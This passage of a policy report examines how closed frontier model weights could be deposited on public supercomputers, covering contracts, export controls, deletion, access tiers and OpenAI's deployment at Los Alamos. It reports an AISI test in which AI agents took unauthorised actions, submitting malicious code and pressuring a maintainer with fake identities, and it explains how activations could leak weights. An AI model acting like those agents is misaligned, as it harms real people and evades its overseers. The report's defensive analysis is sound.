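The ACCESS programme is stricter. It does not support proprietary or confidential work, and it bars use for financial gain. But it also requires users to honour confidentiality agreements, which suggests they may sometimes work with confidential material. ACCESS might therefore accept publishable research on a secret model, but it would not accept a project whose findings the developer could suppress.

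### Which clauses a special contract could replace

The table sorts the main clauses and legal duties by who could change them for a deposit.

| Clause or duty | Where it appears | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no liability for losses | Isambard-AI, LUMI, ACCESS | The host, probably after consulting its insurer |
| Terms that can change during a project | Isambard-AI, LUMI, Leonardo | The host |
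| Staff access to users' files | LUMI | The host, if it can maintain the machine without this access |
| Public listing of projects | LUMI, NAIRR | The host or programme, though a short description would reveal little |
| No commercial use or financial gain | Isambard-AI, ACCESS | The funder |
| Public results | All three programmes, in different forms | The funder, or the host where its terms allow |
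| Export controls, subsidy law, court orders, information requests | All three programmes | Only lawmakers |

The clauses that look worst to a depositor, such as the £1,000 liability cap, are among the easiest to replace. Bristol and LUMI already have separate terms for personal data, and Bristol's include a separate liability limit. Either could write similar terms for model weights. The ban on commercial use looks less serious, but changing it needs a funder's consent, which could take much longer to get.

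### Who could sign, and who would pay

In Britain, the University of Bristol is the obvious signatory, since it runs Isambard-AI and already contracts with users' institutions. It would need UKRI's agreement on commercial use and publication. The grant terms let either body approve users, so either could admit the developer's engineers. The terms also make both bodies responsible for referring ethical issues about the machine to the right authority, which is another reason to involve UKRI. But the university's published extract names nobody who could accept the risk that a stolen model would harm the public.

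In Finland, CSC signs LUMI's user terms as the hosting entity, on behalf of the consortium. It would be the natural party to a deposit contract, but EuroHPC JU would probably have to consent because it is an owner of the machine. No public decision seems to explicitly authorise the JU's Governing Board, or anyone else, to accept a company's secret model.

Under a 2022 decision cited by EuroHPC JU, the board can give free computing time without an open call to initiatives that are strategic for the EU. Destination Earth, an EU project to build a digital model of the planet, has received time this way, and EuroHPC JU lists an October 2026 decision on its access for 2027–2028. A safety project on a deposited model might also qualify, but the award would cover only computing time. CSC would have to agree separately to guard the weights.

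In the United States, nobody has clear authority to accept the risk for NAIRR as a whole. The NAIRR Pilot says organisations that want to contribute resources can contact NSF, but NSF warns that only its Grants and Agreements Officers can make commitments on its behalf, so encouragement from NAIRR's programme staff would not be enough. Bruch and NSF both report that the Operations Center's duties include integrating AI models into the programme. That could cover listing a deposited model on the portal, but neither source mentions storing secret weights.

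The developer would therefore sign with the university or laboratory that ran the machine. Congress could later give NAIRR a more senior decision-maker. One bill would create a steering subcommittee chaired by the director of the White House science office, but that role would not by itself give the director power to take on liability for a theft.

Whoever signed, the developer would probably have to bear most of its own commercial loss. A university might accept a higher liability cap for failures within its control, such as an administrator bypassing the two-person rule. Only a government could cover the damage from a major cyberattack carried out with a stolen model, but in the United States the Antideficiency Act generally prevents federal agencies from promising unlimited compensation unless Congress has authorised it. The parties might have to agree a fixed sum that would not cover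 all of the harm to the public.

### Information requests and government access

Public bodies often have to release documents to anyone who asks. UKRI warns in the grant terms that it may have to disclose information about grants under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which also covers British universities. A request for the weights would almost certainly fail, since the Act has exemptions for trade secrets and commercial interests.

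Someone could also request the deposit contract, a security assessment or emails about an incident. A list of weaknesses would help a thief, but the university could withhold it only if an exemption applied. The contract could require the university to consult the developer before releasing anything, but it could not override the Act. Other hosts have similar duties. State public records laws apply to San Diego and TACC, which belong to state universities, and EU rules on access to documents apply to EuroHPC JU.

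The government might also want to see the model itself. The University of Bristol may share "details of your Research Project or Materials" with UKRI, or with a government or court that requires them. UKRI does not have to show a legal need. "Materials" covers any software or data that a user puts on the machine, so "details" could mean a description of the weights or the files themselves. A deposit contract should bar the university from sharing the files. It could not override a court order, but it could require the university to warn the developer when the law allows it.

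UKRI's right to inspect records is narrower. It covers records of how the university spent the grant, and would not normally extend to a model stored on the machine.

### Moving American weights abroad

Export controls cover technology as well as physical goods, so sending weight files from California to Bristol or Finland could require a licence. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights. In May 2025 it said it would withdraw the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

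The hosts' public terms do not establish whether such a transfer needs a licence in late 2026, and the US government could introduce a new control at short notice. A developer would have to check with the Commerce Department before sending anything. The contract should allow either side to withdraw if the department refuses a licence, and specify what happens to the weights if the rules change during the project.

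American export rules could apply even if the weights stayed in the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national there can count as an export to that person's country. If the weights were controlled, the host would need to know each researcher's nationality. The NAIRR Pilot asked its first applicants to list team members' citizenship because some federal sites restrict access, so a host could collect this information easily.

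European rules add a second set of checks. *Export restrictions and sanctions* (LUMI, 2026) classes LUMI's hardware and services as "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The results of research on the machine can also be dual-use. If a team in Finland fine-tuned an American model, even sending the new version back to California might need approval under Finnish and EU law.

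American restrictions also bind LUMI through its contracts with US suppliers. Users must confirm that they are not on a sanctions list and will not transfer software, results or expertise to restricted countries. If LUMI suspects a breach, it must tell the export control unit of Finland's foreign ministry, and also the police if it suspects a crime. It may inform the project leader too, but it has no stated duty to tell the owner of the files, so the deposit contract would need to add one.

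In Bristol, these duties fall on the user's institution. A developer that deposited weights directly would have no such institution between itself and the university, so the two would have to decide who applied for licences and who checked each researcher's nationality.

### What a depositor could audit

None of these user terms gives a depositor the right to inspect the host's security. *Technical and Organisational Measures* (LUMI, 2026) describes regular internal and external audits, including checks against ISO 27001, but no audits by users. The University of Bristol can ask users for information about their files to check that they are following the terms, but users have no matching right to question the university.

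A contract could create such a right, but on a shared machine, full system logs would also show the developer what unrelated researchers were doing. The host could instead provide a record of every person and program that opened the weight files, and a current list of the administrators who could reach them. An independent auditor could examine everything else and report only what concerned the weights. If the weights had their own nodes, storage and management system, the developer could see almost all the logs without invading anyone's privacy.

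The first audit should take place before the weights arrive, while the developer can still refuse to send them. The developer should also be able to test the system without warning during the project. Surprise tests would be a considerable nuisance for a university that mainly wants to keep the machine busy, and it might reasonably charge for them.

### How the host could prove deletion

Backups are the first difficulty. In February 2026 LUMI warned users that copies of deleted files might remain on backup storage. According to its June list of security measures, it does not back up users' home, project or temporary storage areas. Weights kept in those areas would probably have no backup, but the contract should state this. The University of Bristol does not back up users' files either. The lack of backups suits a depositor, which has its own copy of the weights and wants as few others as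 possible.

LUMI also lets users request a copy of their files for up to 90 days after an account closes, so some files may outlast the project. Fine-tuning creates more copies. A team that fine-tuned the one-terabyte example model and saved a complete version every day for a month would have 30 terabytes to delete.

Encryption can erase all the stored copies at once. The developer sends the weights encrypted and controls the key, which the host's computers receive only while the model is running. Researchers' programs encrypt every fine-tuned version in the same way. When the deposit ends, the developer destroys the key, which makes all the encrypted copies useless, including forgotten ones.

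This does not help if someone copied the decrypted weights or the key while the model was running. The host could reduce that risk by keeping the weights only on local drives in the reserved nodes. The developer would record the drives' serial numbers at the start and watch the host destroy the same drives at the end. A few drives cost very little compared with a frontier model.

An egress limit can provide strong evidence that a thief did not take a copy earlier, which nobody can prove from the drives. At 1 Mb/s, at most 324 gigabytes could leave the machine over the network in 30 days. That is less than a third of the example model and less than a half-size copy of 500 gigabytes, so a thief could not have sent either one during a one-month project if the cap held throughout. More extreme compression might make the files small enough to send, though it would damage the model more. The developer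 would still have to rule out copying to a portable drive.

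## What forms could a separate tier take, and which have been tried?

A contract can settle who is responsible for the weights, but the parties must also decide where the model runs and how closely researchers may inspect its internals. There are five main arrangements, ranging from queries over the internet to a copy on a classified supercomputer. Researchers already use three, one of them only for open models. Nobody appears to have tried the other two with closed weights on a public research machine.

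### Queries to the developer's machines

In the simplest arrangement, the developer keeps the weights and researchers only exchange text with the model. NAIRR's company partners have offered this to eligible US-based researchers since the pilot began in 2024. OpenAI, for example, pledged up to $1 million in credits.

A small grant can pay for many tests. If OpenAI divided its credits equally among 20 teams and charged $10 per million tokens, each team could buy five billion tokens. A test with 1,000 answers of 300 words each uses about 400,000 tokens, so a team could repeat it more than 10,000 times.

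Researchers can measure how often a model makes mistakes or gives dangerous advice, and they can connect it to tools and test it as an agent. They normally cannot see its activations, and they can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that. The developer may also suspend safety researchers' accounts, because their questions can look like attempts to misuse the model.

Developers can relax their filters for partners they trust. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can turn off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Testers then get a truer picture of what a model can do, without needing to hold its weights.

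### A remote inspection service

A remote inspection service lets researchers study a model's internal computations while its weights stay on the host's machines. The NSF-funded National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University does this for open models.

Suppose a researcher wants to find out where a model represents the difference between true and false statements. She writes a short program on her laptop with NNsight, a free software library. The program specifies the text to process, the layers to examine, any changes to make to the activations, and the numbers to return. The library sends these instructions to the service, which runs the text through the model, makes the changes and returns the results. She doesn't have to download the model or find GPUs to run it.

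Several researchers can share one running copy of a model. If 50 teams each ran their own copy of the one-terabyte example model on 13 H100s, they would need 650 GPUs, more than the DeltaAI cluster has. Teams sharing a copy would wait longer for results, but the service could start with about 13 GPUs and add more as demand grew.

Unlike this service, which hosts open weights, a service for closed weights would have to hide them from its users. Blocking downloads of the weight files would not be enough, because activations can reveal weights.

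Much of a model's computation is multiplying a list of numbers, *x*, by a grid of weights, *W*. A researcher who could choose *x* could set one number to 1 and the rest to 0, and the result would be one column of *W*. Repeating this for every position would give her the whole grid. If the grid had 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, she could read all 100 million weights in 10,000 steps. Even if she could only observe the inputs and outputs, she could collect 10,000 sufficiently different pairs and solve for *W*, apart from small rounding errors.

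The service could refuse to let users set activations to arbitrary values, but researchers often need to change activations to test what they do. A better defence is to cap the total data that all users can take out. The stolen columns would take up about as much space as the weights themselves, so with a cap of 1 Mb/s a full copy would still take about three months. The service could also log each experiment and look for users working through the model column by column.

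Fine-tuning could work similarly. The researcher would send her training examples, and the service would train the model, keep the new weights and let her test the result.

This arrangement could safely serve more people than direct access to the machine could, because users would never get an account on the computers that hold the weights. The developer could run the service itself, or a public host could run it on deposited weights. If the developer ran it, nobody would need to make a second copy of the weights, but the developer could see every experiment.

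### A partition borrowed from a public machine

A supercomputing centre could isolate some of its nodes and let the depositor, or an organisation it trusts, decide who uses them and under what rules. FRIDGE divides responsibility this way for health data, but there seems to be no public example of closed weights being held on such a partition.

Computing time would not be a serious obstacle. The example model would fit on four Isambard-AI nodes, where a few dozen vetted researchers could study its activations and fine-tune it with approved tools. Running those nodes for a year would take about 140,000 GPU hours, a tenth of the largest grant under the AI Open Access route.

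The partition could also be temporary. A team might borrow the nodes for one month, run its experiments and return them. The developer's weights would be at risk of theft for less time, and other projects would soon get their GPUs back. This would suit a single study of a particular model better than a permanent service.

Its main weakness is that the depositor can choose the researchers but not the host's administrators, who could do the most damage.

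### A separate cluster on a public site

A host could instead build a smaller supercomputer beside its main one, with its own storage, network, login system, users and administrators. The two could still share the building, electricity and cooling.

Isambard-AI's first phase already has its own hardware and storage, and its 168 GPUs could hold ten copies of the example model, each on four nodes. To turn it into a secure cluster, BriCS would need to give it separate logins and administrators. It would still have the same type of chip as the rest of the machine. BriCS does not appear to have proposed this.

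Staff could become one of the largest continuing costs. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people working 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. If the host wanted two people available at all times to approve sensitive operations, it would need about ten. It could reduce this number by allowing such operations only during working hours and paying an outside company to watch for attacks at night.

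Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, plans to divide its users between separate machines. In July, the National Nuclear Security Administration presented plans for two supercomputers there, Mission and Vision, which HPE will build with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (NNSA, 2026). One is for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science, according to the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026). Having two machines means Los Alamos can apply strict rules to one without imposing them on everybody who needs a supercomputer.

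A public site could do the same for closed weights. A separate cluster would allow the widest range of research, including tests of AI agents on an isolated network designed for them. The host could also choose chips that support confidential computing, which it can't do when it borrows nodes from an existing machine. But a cluster takes years to plan and build, and the host would need some confidence that developers would use it.

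### OpenAI's models on Venado

OpenAI has already placed the weights of a leading model on a government supercomputer. Its *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) announced that the company would work with Microsoft to install a reasoning model on Venado, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers there would share it with those at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two main nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos announced that Venado would move to a classified network.

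The weights of OpenAI's o3 model arrived in May 2025. Keating reports that an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought them in locked metal briefcases. At first, scientists used the system for many kinds of research. By late August it was on the classified network, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said its new work was studying how plutonium ages, guarding against biological threats and other national security research.

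Staff at the three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. The computers at Los Alamos have no connection to the wider internet. Outside researchers cannot apply for time on the model, as they can on NAIRR, because only people with the necessary clearance can use a classified network.

There seems to be no public evidence that anyone uses the deposited copy to study o3's activations or to fine-tune it. The laboratories probably wanted the weights on site so that they could ask o3 about nuclear secrets without sending their questions to OpenAI's servers. This deposit protects the users' data, whereas a deposit for safety research would let users examine the model more closely.

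OpenAI's weights are stored at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which Triad National Security, a private contractor, manages for the National Nuclear Security Administration. OpenAI and the laboratory have not published their agreement, so it is unclear who legally owns the installed copy, who controls any encryption keys and whether the laboratory's administrators can open the files. OpenAI presumably still owns the model and licenses its use.

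Venado has 2,560 GH200 chips, the same type that Isambard-AI uses. If that chip cannot hide data from administrators, OpenAI must trust the laboratory's staff and its physical security. A developer may find it easier to trust people who already guard nuclear secrets than to trust university staff, whatever chips the university has.

OpenAI also gave up some control, because on a closed network it cannot remotely watch for misuse, add a filter or withdraw the model. Somebody would probably have to carry in any update to the model. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised a selective review of proposed uses, and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances.

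Deletion would also be different, because drives that have held classified data normally cannot leave such a site for reuse elsewhere. OpenAI may therefore have to accept the laboratory's assurance that it has destroyed them. If staff fine-tuned the model on nuclear secrets, the new weights would probably be classified too, and OpenAI could not simply remove them from the site.

One year into the partnership, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that the laboratories' use of OpenAI's models on Venado had grown since 2025. There seems to be no public announcement that a specific newer model has replaced o3. In December 2025, OpenAI referred to "advanced reasoning models" on the machine, so Venado may hold more than one.

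Moving Venado to the classified network also cut off several scientific projects that had been using it. Keating describes this as a major reason for building Mission and Vision. A university that turned part of its only supercomputer into a secure zone could face complaints from the projects it displaced, though four nodes would displace far fewer projects than a whole machine.

Venado is good evidence that a developer will let a leading model run on someone else's machines when the host has strong security and an important reason to hold a copy. It is weaker evidence that a developer would put such a model on a public research computer, because Los Alamos already had guards, cleared staff and a closed network. Venado also does little for independent safety research, since outsiders cannot use it and cleared researchers might need permission to publish their results.

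### What the Genesis Mission has added

The US government launched the Genesis Mission in late 2025 to speed up science with AI and double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. The Department of Energy (DOE) leads it. Keating gives its initial budget as $320 million. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that it had become a $5 billion programme by July 2026. Los Alamos and Sandia are to lead 13 of its projects, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

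For closed models, it has so far mainly been a route to new agreements. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a memorandum the company and DOE signed that December. The memorandum covers sharing information and expertise, and leaves individual projects to later agreements. The announcement mentions the existing models on Venado but no new deposit of weights.

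It also describes an event where more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and reported how well the models did. A laboratory can therefore give many scientists experience with closed models without putting each scientist on a classified network.

A later agreement under the memorandum could place weights on a less restricted machine, perhaps Vision. That would come closer to what a public programme needs, especially if outside safety researchers could use the machine. DOE has not announced such a plan. The scientific goals of the Genesis Mission give DOE more reason to use models to study fusion or new materials than to look for faults in them.

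### What the AI Security Institute had to change

The AI Security Institute specialises in testing dangerous models, so its experience is a useful warning for a university. In July 2026, AI agents in one of its hacking tests took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

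AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the internet and turned off the developers' cyber filters. Its general security monitoring did not catch the unauthorised behaviour until three days after it began, when data started leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped the tests within about an hour. No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines, which kept the agents away from AISI's other systems.

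AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that it had completed the first phase of improvements, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing. It had made three main changes:

- Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, where they had previously allowed it by default in these tests. Finer controls restrict what the agent can reach.
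- Monitoring follows each test as it runs. AISI wanted a system that could flag or block an unauthorised action immediately.
- Staff reconsider the design of each test and its surroundings. They had promised to check that an agent could solve its task in the intended way, because some of the July tasks had contained errors that made this appear impossible.

These changes took a specialist government body about two months, and more work remains. A university with fewer experts should expect to need longer and would be wise to finish the work before accepting a model. In a follow-up later in October, AISI (2026) argued that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

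The July agents reached their targets through AISI's internet connection and did not need access to their own weights, so keeping the weights with the developer would not prevent a similar attack. Any host that lets researchers connect a closed model to tools therefore needs to restrict the model's actions, even if the host only sends queries to the developer's servers.

A remote inspection service that gave the model no tools would avoid this danger. It could leave agent tests to a specialist site.

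### Separate tier, shared tier or the developer's own systems?

The NAIRR Task Force made the clearest public case for a separate tier in its plan for NAIRR-Secure, though the plan was meant for sensitive data, not closed weights. RAND also favours keeping weights apart from other work, as do Thiergart and colleagues. A few dozen researchers can tolerate slow approvals and a closed network, but thousands of ordinary users would lose a lot of time to rules that don't benefit their work.

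The main argument against a separate cluster is cost, because it needs expensive chips and permanent staff even when no developer has deposited a model. It would also put several valuable targets in one place if more than one developer used it. The host could reduce the cost by starting with a borrowed partition, but would have to accept its weaker protection against administrators.

Prout and colleagues at Lincoln Laboratory favour making shared supercomputers safer, as do Guo and colleagues in their guides for NIST. Better separation and encryption would benefit every project, including those run by hospitals and start-ups that will never use a closed frontier model.

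This is a good reason to improve the shared tier but a much weaker reason to put closed weights there, because the usual administrators would still have access and a strict limit on outgoing data would hinder ordinary science. Hosts can justify most of the improvements by their value to existing users and consider a deposit of weights separately.

Judging by what they do, developers mostly prefer to keep the weights on their own systems. This avoids creating a second copy of them, and developers already have the hardware and security staff. They could give visiting researchers access to their newest model without building anything at a university. A visitor could work in the developer's office or use a restricted connection from elsewhere.

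The difficulty is keeping the research independent of the developer. An outside body such as UKRI or AISI would have to choose the projects, so that the developer could not turn away its critics. The agreement could also let the team publish its findings without the developer's approval, except for details that would expose the weights.

To make results reproducible, the developer would also have to promise to keep the exact version of the model for a few years and let a second team repeat the experiments. Storing one terabyte costs little, but the developer would also need to keep the old software working and find GPUs for the second team.

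The developer would still control the software that returned the activations, so a dishonest company could alter the numbers or show researchers a better-behaved model than the one it sold. Researchers could catch a crude substitution by comparing the model's answers with those of the public version, but small changes in the activations would be much harder to detect.

A deposit solves part of this problem, because the host can choose and inspect the software that reads the activations. Researchers would still have to check that the deposited weights were those of the public model. They could send the same questions to both models and compare the answers, although filters and differences in how GPUs round numbers would make this harder.

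For most studies of closed models, a remote inspection service on the developer's machines would offer the best balance of research benefit and risk. It creates no second copy of the weights, lets researchers go well beyond ordinary queries and could serve people at many universities. A deposit of the weights makes more sense when the public needs evidence that does not depend on the developer's honesty, or when researchers must use data they cannot send to the company, as at Los Alamos.

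The table compares the five arrangements with the eight requirements for a host. The last column covers what is public about Venado, and the other columns describe what each arrangement could provide for a closed model. The final row gives rough estimates of how many people could use each arrangement.

| | Queries only | Remote inspection service | Borrowed partition | Separate cluster | Classified system (Venado) |
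|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accountable operator | Yes: the developer | Yes, if one body runs the service | Difficult: host and depositor share control | Yes | Triad manages the laboratory for NNSA |
| Isolation from other users | Developer's responsibility | Needs dedicated nodes; users have no accounts on them | Reserved nodes, but some shared systems | Own machines, storage and network | Closed network; dedicated nodes not public |
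| Egress limits | Limits on queries and answers | Essential, because activations can reveal weights | Host must add a hardware cap | Host can build in a cap | No internet connection; other limits not public |
| Protection in storage and in use | Developer's responsibility | Depends on the operator's chips | Depends on existing chips; apparently incomplete on Isambard-AI | Host can buy suitable chips | Storage not public; chips apparently cannot protect weights in use |
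| Limits on administrators | Developer's own staff | Operator must add them | Weak if the host's usual staff keep access | Host can appoint separate staff and require two people | Not public beyond the rules for a classified network |
| Vetted users | Light checks, stricter for unfiltered models | Moderate checks | Full vetting | Full vetting | Security clearance |
| Monitoring and prompt notice | Developer sees the queries | Operator can record every experiment | Host must agree to alert the depositor | Host can provide both | Not public |
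| Contract on liability, audit and deletion | Not needed for weights | Needed if the developer does not run the service | Needed, with duties split between the parties | Needed | An agreement exists, but its terms are not public |
| Breadth of access | Thousands of researchers | Hundreds, perhaps more | A few dozen | A few dozen for the most sensitive work | Cleared staff at three laboratories |
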